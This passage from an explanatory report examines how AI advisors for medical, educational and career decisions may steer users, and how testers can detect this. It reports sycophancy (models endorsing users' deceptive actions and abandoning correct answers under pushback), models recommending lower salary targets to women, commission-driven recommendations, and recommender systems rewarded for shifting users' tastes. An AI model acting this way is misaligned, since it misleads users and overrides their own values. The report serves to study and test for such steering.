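| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |

The first column of figures means that a patient who says nothing about her values gets more or less aggressive advice depending on which model her clinic uses. The default can also vary by illness. GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4 for the heart case and 3 for the cancer case. Older systems had defaults too. IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life, not by quality of life, which critics called "machine paternalism" (Zohny, Allen and colleagues, 2025, *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*).

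In every trial that included a patient's values, all four models reported acknowledging them, and they nearly always reported that the values had influenced the recommendation. So a patient can't conclude that an advisor has used her values just because it repeats them.

Basu describes the shifts as modest, but the index makes them look smaller. A model that starts at 2 can go down by only one point, yet the formula divides by four. Half of the eight directional statements push up and half push down, so even a model that moved as far as the scale allowed every time would average only 0.5 on them. The other four statements weren't meant to change aggressiveness. Compared with that maximum of 0.5, DeepSeek-R1's 0.27 is fairly large. Nobody worked out how far the ratings should have moved, either, and the best treatment for chest pain may be the same for a cautious patient and a bold one.

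The directions are easier to interpret. In all three of Gemini 3 Pro's failures, its rating didn't change. One involved the patient who said quality of life mattered more to her than length of life and she wanted fewer burdensome side effects.

Basu also tested six changes to the instructions, using GPT-5.2 and the heart case. With the original instructions, the model had shifted in the right direction for only four of the eight statements. Two changes raised this to five: making the model score each treatment against several criteria, and making it declare its default leanings first. Showing it worked examples, or asking what it would recommend to a patient with opposite values, produced larger shifts, but no more of them were in the right direction. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering made the shifts slightly smaller. Adding a second pass by an "ethics auditor" changed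 nothing, unsurprisingly, since the auditor's comments never went back to the model. None of the six effects was statistically significant.

This pilot used only two cases, ran each once, and had the models rate their own advice on a scale that no clinician has checked. It is good evidence that a model can acknowledge someone's values without using them, but weak evidence about which model does better.

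The knee example suggests a more reliable method. The model can look up and explain the scores, the user can supply the weights, and a few lines of code can calculate the weighted sum, much as the most effective decision aids do. The scores may still be wrong, but the model can't leave out the user's weights without anyone noticing.

### A trial with doctors and patients

Doctors can judge things that a self-rating misses. Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, built a tool on OpenAI's o3 for young people with this long-term joint disease, which begins before age 16. The tool uses a patient's history and preferences to suggest up to two drug plans. Three specialists from two countries rated its advice for ten real cases.

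The tool's recommendations were acceptable in 97% of ratings for safety, 97% for acknowledging the patient's preferences, 70% for appropriate treatment, and 60% for factual accuracy. In three of the five weakest cases, the tool recommended methotrexate, a standard first drug, to patients who had already taken it and whose disease had needed a stronger combination.

The tool chose the same types of drug as each specialist in only one case out of ten, but the specialists matched each other in one case at most. Because the specialists agreed so rarely, a mismatch with them can't show that the tool was wrong. Their disagreement also shows that there is a lot of room for preferences to decide the choice of drug.

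The study can't show whether the preferences affected the drug plan. GPT-5 had invented them, and nobody changed them to see whether the plan changed too. The 97% figure measures how often preferences were acknowledged, and Basu's models acknowledged them every time.

Barbaric and colleagues also showed the tool to 34 patients, most of them aged 12 to 18. The patients liked the preference questionnaire because it made them think before an appointment. But when asked whether the tool would help them choose a medicine, 52% answered "maybe". Several planned to ask their doctor about its suggestions, which seems appropriate given the tool's scores.

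### Advice that depends on who the user seems to be

Users also reveal things they don't mean as instructions, such as a name or a remark about money. Researchers use matched prompts to test whether these details change the advice. The prompts are identical except for one detail, and each version is sent to a model many times. If the answers differ more between versions than between repeats of the same version, the detail is changing the advice.

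In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) tested four AI models with 80,000 requests for help negotiating a job offer. The invented candidates had the same qualifications, and only names and pronouns indicated their gender. All four recommended lower salary targets for women. The gap was $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. They placed remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men. In an earlier round of 6,000 open-ended requests, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, although no candidate had said anything about children.

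Income has a similar effect on college advice when the model knows little else. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) collected 243,000 answers from six models playing a school counsellor. Given only a label for the student, the models scored low-income students 0.42 points lower than "a student" and affluent students 0.47 points higher, on a four-point scale from going straight to work to attending a good university.

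African American girls scored higher than the unlabelled student, so not every gap followed familiar prejudices. Across all groups, the average gap fell from 0.19 points when descriptions were vague to 0.07 when they gave concrete facts such as grades and attendance. GPT-5.2 showed the least bias, and Grok 4.1 Fast showed the largest differences by income.

In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models to recommend master's programmes to students of 40 nationalities. Between 52% and 80% of the suggested programmes were in the United States or Britain. The models tended to recommend engineering to men and social sciences to women, but the basic request did not include what the student had studied, so they had to guess. These models are now old and were never strong, so the percentages are weak evidence about current advisors.

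The medical results on patient income conflict. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study of nine models and 1,000 emergency cases, in which the models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income patients. But in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, by Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), the low-income label raised recommendations for scans by four percentage points. The effects in that study were smaller when the case gave clearer diagnostic information.

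The best evidence against a general racial bias is Young and Matthews (2026), *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, which tested 24 configurations of 17 models on descriptions of patients in pain. It found no significant difference in any of 1,386 comparisons by race or sex after correcting for the number of tests. Differences in the models' judgments of pain severity were too small to matter. The results for strong painkillers are less precise, and gaps of about 20 percentage points remain possible in one part of the study. The choice of model mattered far more, with the share of answers recommending the higher opioid dose for the same white male patient ranging from 6% to 93%.

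Young and Matthews also stress that a model often changes its answer when nobody has changed the question. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) shows how this variation can be mistaken for a gender difference. When models suggested five jobs for matched male and female CVs, on average between two and a half and four of the man's five titles were missing from the woman's list. A small check with GPT-4o-mini found no detectable difference beyond what came from asking the same question twice. The models still put a managerial job first slightly more often for men, by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, and the men's CVs also contained more phrases about leadership.

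The way researchers signal identity also affects the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) signalled race through names, dialect, past conversations or a plain label in 14.8 million requests for advice. The gap between Black and white users sometimes changed direction depending on the signal. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) found more bias with plain labels than with subtler signals. Few users describe themselves with a label like "low-income student", so experiments that use one may overstate the bias in ordinary conversations. Labels can't explain the salary gaps, which appeared with names alone.

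Models may tend to fall back on stereotypes when information about the user is missing. The students' grades provided that information. The job candidates had given their qualifications but not their priorities, so the models had to assume what those were.

### When a personal fact is relevant

An advisor should consider facts about a user that change what an option would do for her or whether she can have it. A student's nationality can determine her fees and whether she needs a visa. A patient's sex matters if a drug is dangerous in pregnancy, and a family's income determines which universities it can afford without a scholarship.

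An advisor can't tell from income whether a student would enjoy a demanding course. If it quietly leaves out expensive universities because he seems poor, he never learns that one of them might have waived his fees. The advisor should show him the price after financial aid and let him decide.

Using a fact about someone to guess what they want is harder to judge, because the guess may be right more often than not. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men would put flexible hours first, and an advisor has equal numbers of each. Guessing from gender would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the advisor ignored gender. But asking takes one question and would be right nearly every time. When asking is that easy, relying on the guess is steering because it replaces the user's values with those of a group, so the advisor has to ask both men and women.

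This defence doesn't work for the salary targets anyway, since hardly anyone prefers less money for the same job. If an employer is likely to react badly when a woman asks for more, the advisor should tell her so and let her weigh the risk, rather than lower her target without telling her.

### Agreeing with the user's first idea

An advisor can also follow the user too closely. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them whether or not they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. On medical and mathematical questions, models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed, according to research summarised in *A Rational Analysis of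 the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026).

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes people more extreme, using 1,500 people and 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or decided alone.

The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet after using it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected them to end up further apart. A version told to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but didn't leave them further apart than no chat did.

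Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learn from the conversation and discount the AI's flattery. Users' improved accuracy on questions with a right answer supports this. People who seldom use AI moved less from their initial leaning, possibly because they haven't learned to discount its praise.

This is only partly reassuring for schools, jobs and treatments. The gardener and her neighbour have opposite preferences because they want different things, and an advisor that brought them closer together might be moving both towards its own default. Conlon and Schwardmann found about as much convergence on matters of taste as on matters of fact, but their data can't show whether the people deciding on matters of taste got closer to what they wanted. The experiment also didn't include choices about degrees or operations.

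The knee table helps distinguish proper responsiveness from sycophancy. The gardener's values should change the weights, and medical evidence should change the scores. If she opens with "I think I should just have the operation", that alone should change neither. A sycophantic advisor would exaggerate the pain relief and understate the trouble with kneeling until surgery ranked first.

Asking which option she leans towards is still useful, because her answer may show that the table is incomplete. If her weights favour exercise but she still leans towards surgery, the advisor should point out the conflict and ask what is missing from the table. Perhaps her sister can look after her this spring but not next year. That is a good reason for surgery, and the advisor can add it as a fourth column and recalculate the totals.

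## Testing an advisor for steering

The gardener can notice that her own table lacks a column, but she can't see whether the advisor is steering thousands of other patients. Finding that out takes a test, and the tester first has to decide what to compare people's choices with.

### Which preference counts

Suppose Zhang Qi's son starts a conversation wanting to study in Shenzhen and ends it wanting Xi'an. A tester could judge the advisor by what the son wanted beforehand, what he wants afterward, what he would want if he were fully informed, or what he thinks a few years later.

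Judging the advisor by his earlier preference would penalize it for every change of mind, even one that comes from learning what rents are in Shenzhen. He may also have had no real view of big cities to begin with. Judging the advisor by his new preference would give it a perfect score for manipulating him successfully.

Nobody can observe his fully informed preference, though it sounds better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also considers it only a partial answer, because people's values can change through drift, choice or learning, and in the first two cases the later values are no better informed than the earlier ones. Waiting a few years gives him experience of only one city, and after four years in Xi'an he will have friends there, as he would have had in Shenzhen.

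The philosopher L. A. Paul has explained why some choices are especially hard to judge in these ways. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't know what it will be like for them, and the experience may change what they care about. Leaving home at 18 may be similar. Other philosophers reply that people can often estimate how they would feel from partly similar experiences, such as a month at a summer school. Chang's *Transformative Choices* distinguishes cases where a later event changes the person from cases where the choice itself does. If committing to Xi'an makes the boy care more about robotics, his later approval can't show that the advice suited him before.

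A changed answer can also be noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes random variation in people's moral preferences, which an AI should ignore, from changes it should follow, such as those that come from gradually forming a view. Even without an advisor, the Americans who compared life stories changed about a quarter of their choices when asked again.

### Comparing with changes one trusts

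Researchers who study content recommendation met this problem earlier. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, don't try to define which changes in taste are bad. They choose a few changes they trust, call them "safe shifts", and measure how far a system moves people away from them. At each step, the distance is

Distance = value of what the user chose, by her present tastes − value of the same choice, by the tastes she would have had under a trusted shift

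Suppose the boy now values the Xi'an programme at 80 out of 100, and he would have valued it at 55 without the advisor. The tester can use this 25-point difference to decide where to look for steering, but it doesn't prove that the advisor steered him.

Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender system to maximise simulated users' long-term engagement. It scored 7.49 by the tastes users ended up with, but −0.08 by the tastes they started with and −1.09 by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The last two sets of tastes were baselines, and with a penalty for moving users away from both, the three scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. The penalty worked about as well when the system had to learn from past data how users' tastes change.

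The researchers set up the simulation so that a system would gain from shifting tastes. The results therefore show that the method can work, but not how often real systems shift people's tastes. The baseline is also open to objection. Without an advisor, the family in Guangzhou knew only the universities near home, so an advisor that widened the boy's choice would look suspicious. Random recommendations also aren't the same as no recommendations. No list of trusted changes will be complete, so the method will penalise some harmless changes.

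*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compared eight standards, including a person's initial, current and final preferences. Each either gave the AI a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious to be useful.

One of their examples is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If the designer adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories scores higher than doing nothing from the third exposure onwards. A company that measures only user satisfaction would reward an AI for doing this.

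Using the initial preference can go wrong too. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter rule, under which an AI may influence someone only if every version of that person the AI could bring about would rate the outcome at least as highly as the outcome without an AI. Telling the boy that the Shenzhen programme accepts his exam subjects would probably pass, because he would want to know this whichever city he ended up preferring. But in some of their examples, the AI can satisfy the rule only by doing nothing.

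The most practical standard for testing an advisor is what similar people choose after getting the same balanced facts without the advisor. This standard isn't perfect, but a tester can observe it, and noise affects people with and without the advisor equally. The tester should also record each person's priorities beforehand and look most closely at choices that those priorities don't support.

It helps to ask people which ways of changing their minds they would accept. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls these preference-change preferences. The boy might welcome new facts about Xi'an but object to being asked the same question three times. The paper adds that a weak preference of this kind shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one.

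### Simulated users with known preferences

The cheapest test uses an LLM to play users whose preferences the tester has written down. The advisor interviews each simulated user and recommends an option. The tester calculates the *regret*, which is the value to that user of the best available option minus the value of the recommended one. Gita cared most about sound but was recommended the comfortable headphones, so her regret was 0.760 − 0.525 = 0.235. Hugo was recommended the same pair, but his regret was zero because he cared most about comfort.

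A tester can't distinguish steering from ordinary bad advice by average regret alone, so they also have to look at the direction of the mistakes. For example, they could simulate 100 students who would be better off in Shenzhen and 100 who would be better off in Xi'an, then compare how often the advisor sends each group to the wrong city.

| Advisor | Wrongly sent to Xi'an | Wrongly sent to Shenzhen |
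|---|---|---|
| Careless | 10 | 10 |
| Tilted | 18 | 2 |

Both advisors make 20 mistakes, so if every mistake is equally bad for the student, their average regret is the same. But if mistakes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 2 would occur about once in 2,500 tests.

Simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. They usually have clear preferences, answer patiently and aren't embarrassed to answer in front of a parent. A model can also be wrong about how people make trade-offs, as GPT-5.4 was about income and a longer life. If the same model plays the user and the advisor, both may give salary the most weight, and the test won't reveal this shared bias. Simulated users with fixed preferences also can't show what happens when a conversation creates a preference.

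If an advisor steers simulated users, that is a good reason to fix it, but passing the test is only weak evidence that it is safe. The tester can make the simulation more realistic by basing the simulated users on interviews with real applicants and having some of these users forget things, contradict themselves or say "I don't know". A small comparison with real people would then show whether the advisor makes the same mistakes with them.

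### Changing one detail, then changing who pays

As in the salary experiment, the tester can use prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as a name, to see whether that detail changes the advice. If the advisor asks questions, the tester has to match whole conversations, so the simulated user must answer from the same written preferences in both versions, even if the advisor's questions differ.

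The tester should also change a fact that ought to matter. An advisor that recommends Xi'an to everyone would pass every test that changes only irrelevant details, but it would fail when the student said he couldn't live far from the sea. It is better to test many different students a few times each than to run one student's conversation 1,500 times, which would measure precisely how the advisor treats that student but show little about how it treats anyone else.

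Matched prompts can't detect a bias that affects everybody equally. If the advisor favours big cities equally for boys and girls, comparing its answers for the two groups will show no difference.

If testers suspect that money is steering the advice, they can change which option benefits the provider. The same simulated students talk to the advisor once when Xi'an pays a commission, once when Shenzhen does and once when neither does. Suppose the advisor recommends Xi'an to 52%, 38% and 40% of them, respectively. If there are enough students to rule out chance, the commissions must explain the differences, because nothing else has changed. Xi'an's commission moves the advice by 12 points and Shenzhen's by only 2, so the advisor doesn't respond equally to both commissions.

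The swap misses anything the operator did before the conversation, such as removing universities that don't pay. It also requires access to the advisor's instructions, which outsiders rarely have. Outsiders could instead compare recommendations before and after a university starts paying, with universities whose contracts didn't change as controls. That works only if the operator discloses the dates, and recommendations could also change because the university improved its courses or advertised elsewhere at the same time.

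Checking transcripts for differences between the options that the advisor never asked about lets the tester examine real conversations. But these checks miss anything outside the list of attributes, as kneeling was for the gardener, and they can't distinguish someone like Gita from someone like Hugo when both give the same answers. The checker also makes mistakes. To estimate how often it misses an omission, the tester can delete an important question from each of 50 good transcripts. If the checker notices 40 of the deletions, it probably misses about a fifth of such omissions elsewhere.

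### A randomised comparison with a questionnaire

None of these tests measures how the advisor affects people's decisions. To measure that, the tester needs real applicants. Everyone first records their priorities and which option they are leaning towards. A randomly chosen half then talk to the advisor, and the others fill in a neutral questionnaire that gives the same facts about the same options. The tester compares what the two groups submit, not just what they say they will choose.

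Suppose 40% of the questionnaire group choose Xi'an, and the tester wants to be able to detect a rise to 45%. The usual targets are 5% significance, which limits false alarms to one in 20 when there is no effect, and 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a true rise of this size four times out of five. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

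Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With 0.40 and 0.45, this gives

7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,530

so the trial needs about 3,060 people in total.

| Share choosing Xi'an after using the advisor | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 385 |
| 45% | 1,530 |
| 42% | 9,500 |
| 41% | 37,800 |

If a fifth of participants never report their choice, the required sample rises from 1,530 to about 1,910. Assigning whole schools instead of individual students, so that classmates don't compare notes, raises it further. With 30 students per school and a correlation of 0.02 between schoolmates' choices, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.02, or 1.58, to about 3,020.

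Few academic trials are large enough to detect a shift of one percentage point, but if a million people used the advisor for this choice, that shift would change the outcome for 10,000 of them. A company with that many users could run a large enough trial in an ordinary week. Effects this small will probably stay hidden unless companies test for them or let outsiders do so.

The groups may differ for reasons other than steering. For example, the advisor may have explained the fees better than the questionnaire did. The tester should therefore check whether the extra people who chose Xi'an had priorities that fit it.

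Finding no difference between the groups doesn't rule out steering either. If the advisor wrongly moves 10% of users towards Xi'an and another 10% towards Shenzhen, the totals stay the same. To catch this, the tester has to count how many people in each group chose an option that their own recorded priorities ranked lower.

The questionnaire can steer people too, because somebody decided which attributes to include. A tester can guard against this by having two teams write separate questionnaires and assigning people at random to one or the other. If the two questionnaires' results differ from each other as much as the advisor's results differ from either, the tester has no stable baseline and can't attribute the difference to the advisor.

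### Following people up

Some harm appears only after the decision, so a tester can ask participants a year later whether they would make the same choice again, and check how many have switched courses, left the job or dropped out. The regret participants report is a feeling, which can differ from the regret calculated for a simulated user. For example, a student in the best available programme may still be miserable because of a broken friendship.

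Records of switching and dropout are more objective, but detecting differences in rare outcomes takes large trials. If 6% of students in the questionnaire group drop out in the first year, detecting a rate of 8% in the other group would take about 2,550 people in each group. Students also leave for reasons unrelated to the advice, such as money or illness. Random assignment should spread these reasons evenly between the groups, but they still make the effect of the advice harder to detect.

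Follow-up surveys can understate regret because unhappy people may be less likely to reply. If 20% of users regret their choice but only 40% of them reply, compared with 80% of the others, the survey will find regret among 11% of respondents. People who have adapted to a choice may also be content with it, and even praise the advisor, when the advisor pushed them into it. Low regret is therefore not a reason to pass an advisor that failed the earlier tests.

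### Measures from medicine

Medical researchers have long measured decisions as well as their results. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) recommends that trials of AI tools in surgery measure knowledge, decisional conflict, value concordance and regret, among other outcomes. It cites a review of 58 trials, with 14,981 people considering planned surgery, in which decision support reduced decisional conflict and improved knowledge, preparedness and decision quality. Evidence on LLM-assisted consent still comes mainly from simulations and studies of documents.

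*Decisional conflict* is a person's uncertainty about what to choose and their feeling of being uninformed, unsupported or unclear about their values. The standard scale has 16 statements and runs from 0, for no conflict, to 100. A low score is usually a good sign, but someone may also feel no conflict because an advisor has skilfully steered them. The gardener might feel more torn after learning that many people can't kneel comfortably after a knee replacement, even though she would be deciding better.

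*Value concordance* means that the choice matches what the person says matters to them. This is closer to what the tester wants to know, but the result depends on who measured the values and when. If the advisor asks Gita only whether she prefers comfort to battery life, and she says comfort, the comfortable headphones count as a match whatever else she cares about. The tester should therefore measure values before the person meets the advisor, using a separate and fuller set of questions. Even then, researchers have to decide what counts as a match. A patient who gives pain 50 points and kneeling 30 could reasonably choose either treatment, but a yes-or-no measure may count one choice as a mistake.

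Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for testing whether an advisor steers people. In a British experiment that Koliou and colleagues describe, people read about a consent conversation. When an AI supported the conversation, 87.6% thought the consent was valid but only 59.5% were satisfied. When the researchers attributed the same exchange to a junior doctor or a surgeon, satisfaction was above 93%, so the ratings partly reflected who people thought was speaking.

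The most useful combination is probably a knowledge test, value concordance based on separately measured priorities, and the share of people choosing each option. If concordance and decisional conflict both fall, the advisor may be making people confident about choices that don't suit them.

### What European law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when the technique has the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a harmful way. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

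The 2021 draft, which *Recognising the importance of preference change* quotes, covered only subliminal techniques and physical or psychological harm. The final law is broader but still much narrower than the definition of steering. A chatbot that led someone to buy slightly worse headphones wouldn't cause significant harm, but one that deceptively pushed a person in debt towards payday loans might. A one-sided set of questions about degrees is harder to classify, since a regulator would have to show that the technique was manipulative or deceptive and that the wrong degree caused significant harm. A randomised trial could help show that users made decisions they otherwise wouldn't have made, but it wouldn't prove either of those things.

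The Act also imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Its list of high-risk systems covers education and employment only for specified uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put most advice tools outside that list.

| Tool | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
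|---|---|
| Recommends degree programmes to school pupils from their stated preferences | No |
| Answers applicants' general questions on behalf of a university | No |
| Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker who runs the tool herself | No |
| Matches jobseekers with vacancies for an employment agency | Yes |
| Assigns pupils to public schools by address, siblings and capacity | Yes |

Whether a tool counts as high-risk depends on whether it informs someone's own choice or helps an institution decide about them. The European Commission says a jobseeker's own tool may indirectly affect her success, but she controls it and only she sees the results. That distinction makes sense for the risk of unfair selection, but it doesn't address the risk that the tool steers her. The same ranking of vacancies is high-risk when an agency's caseworker uses it, but not when she reads it alone at home, where nobody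 is there to question it.

Payment could affect whether a job advisor counts as high-risk. The draft always treats AI that places targeted job advertisements as high-risk if it profiles people. A careers chatbot that uses a conversation to decide which paid vacancies to show might therefore fall under the rules, even though the user started the conversation. The education list has no similar entry for advertising, so a chatbot that promotes degrees for a commission could fall outside them. Operators also can't avoid the duties by splitting a system into parts. If an advisor passes a candidate's answers to an employer's ranking tool, regulators may have to assess the two together.

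These guidelines aren't binding. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. The National Law Review reported that an amendment effective 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for education, employment and the other listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that the amendment left the existing bans in place, so the ban on harmful manipulation applies now.

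Treatment advisors may face separate checks because software with a medical purpose can count as a medical device. Those checks mainly concern safety and performance, so a tool could pass them and still describe surgery more favorably than exercise.

### China's rules

China regulates the technology behind application tools through general rules. Its *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendations for Internet Information Services*, in force since March 2022, cover systems that generate, rank or personalise content. Providers must tell users that they use such algorithms and explain the basic principles. They must also let users switch off recommendations based on personal characteristics, and choose or delete the labels used to make them. A student whom a tool has labelled with a personality type should therefore be able to delete the label before it affects his list of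 universities.

The provisions also require companies to review their algorithms and the results regularly, and forbid designs that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They include no measure of whether advice suits the person receiving it. A company could review how many families open its 40-page reports and how many pay for extras without comparing the recommended programmes with what the students wanted.
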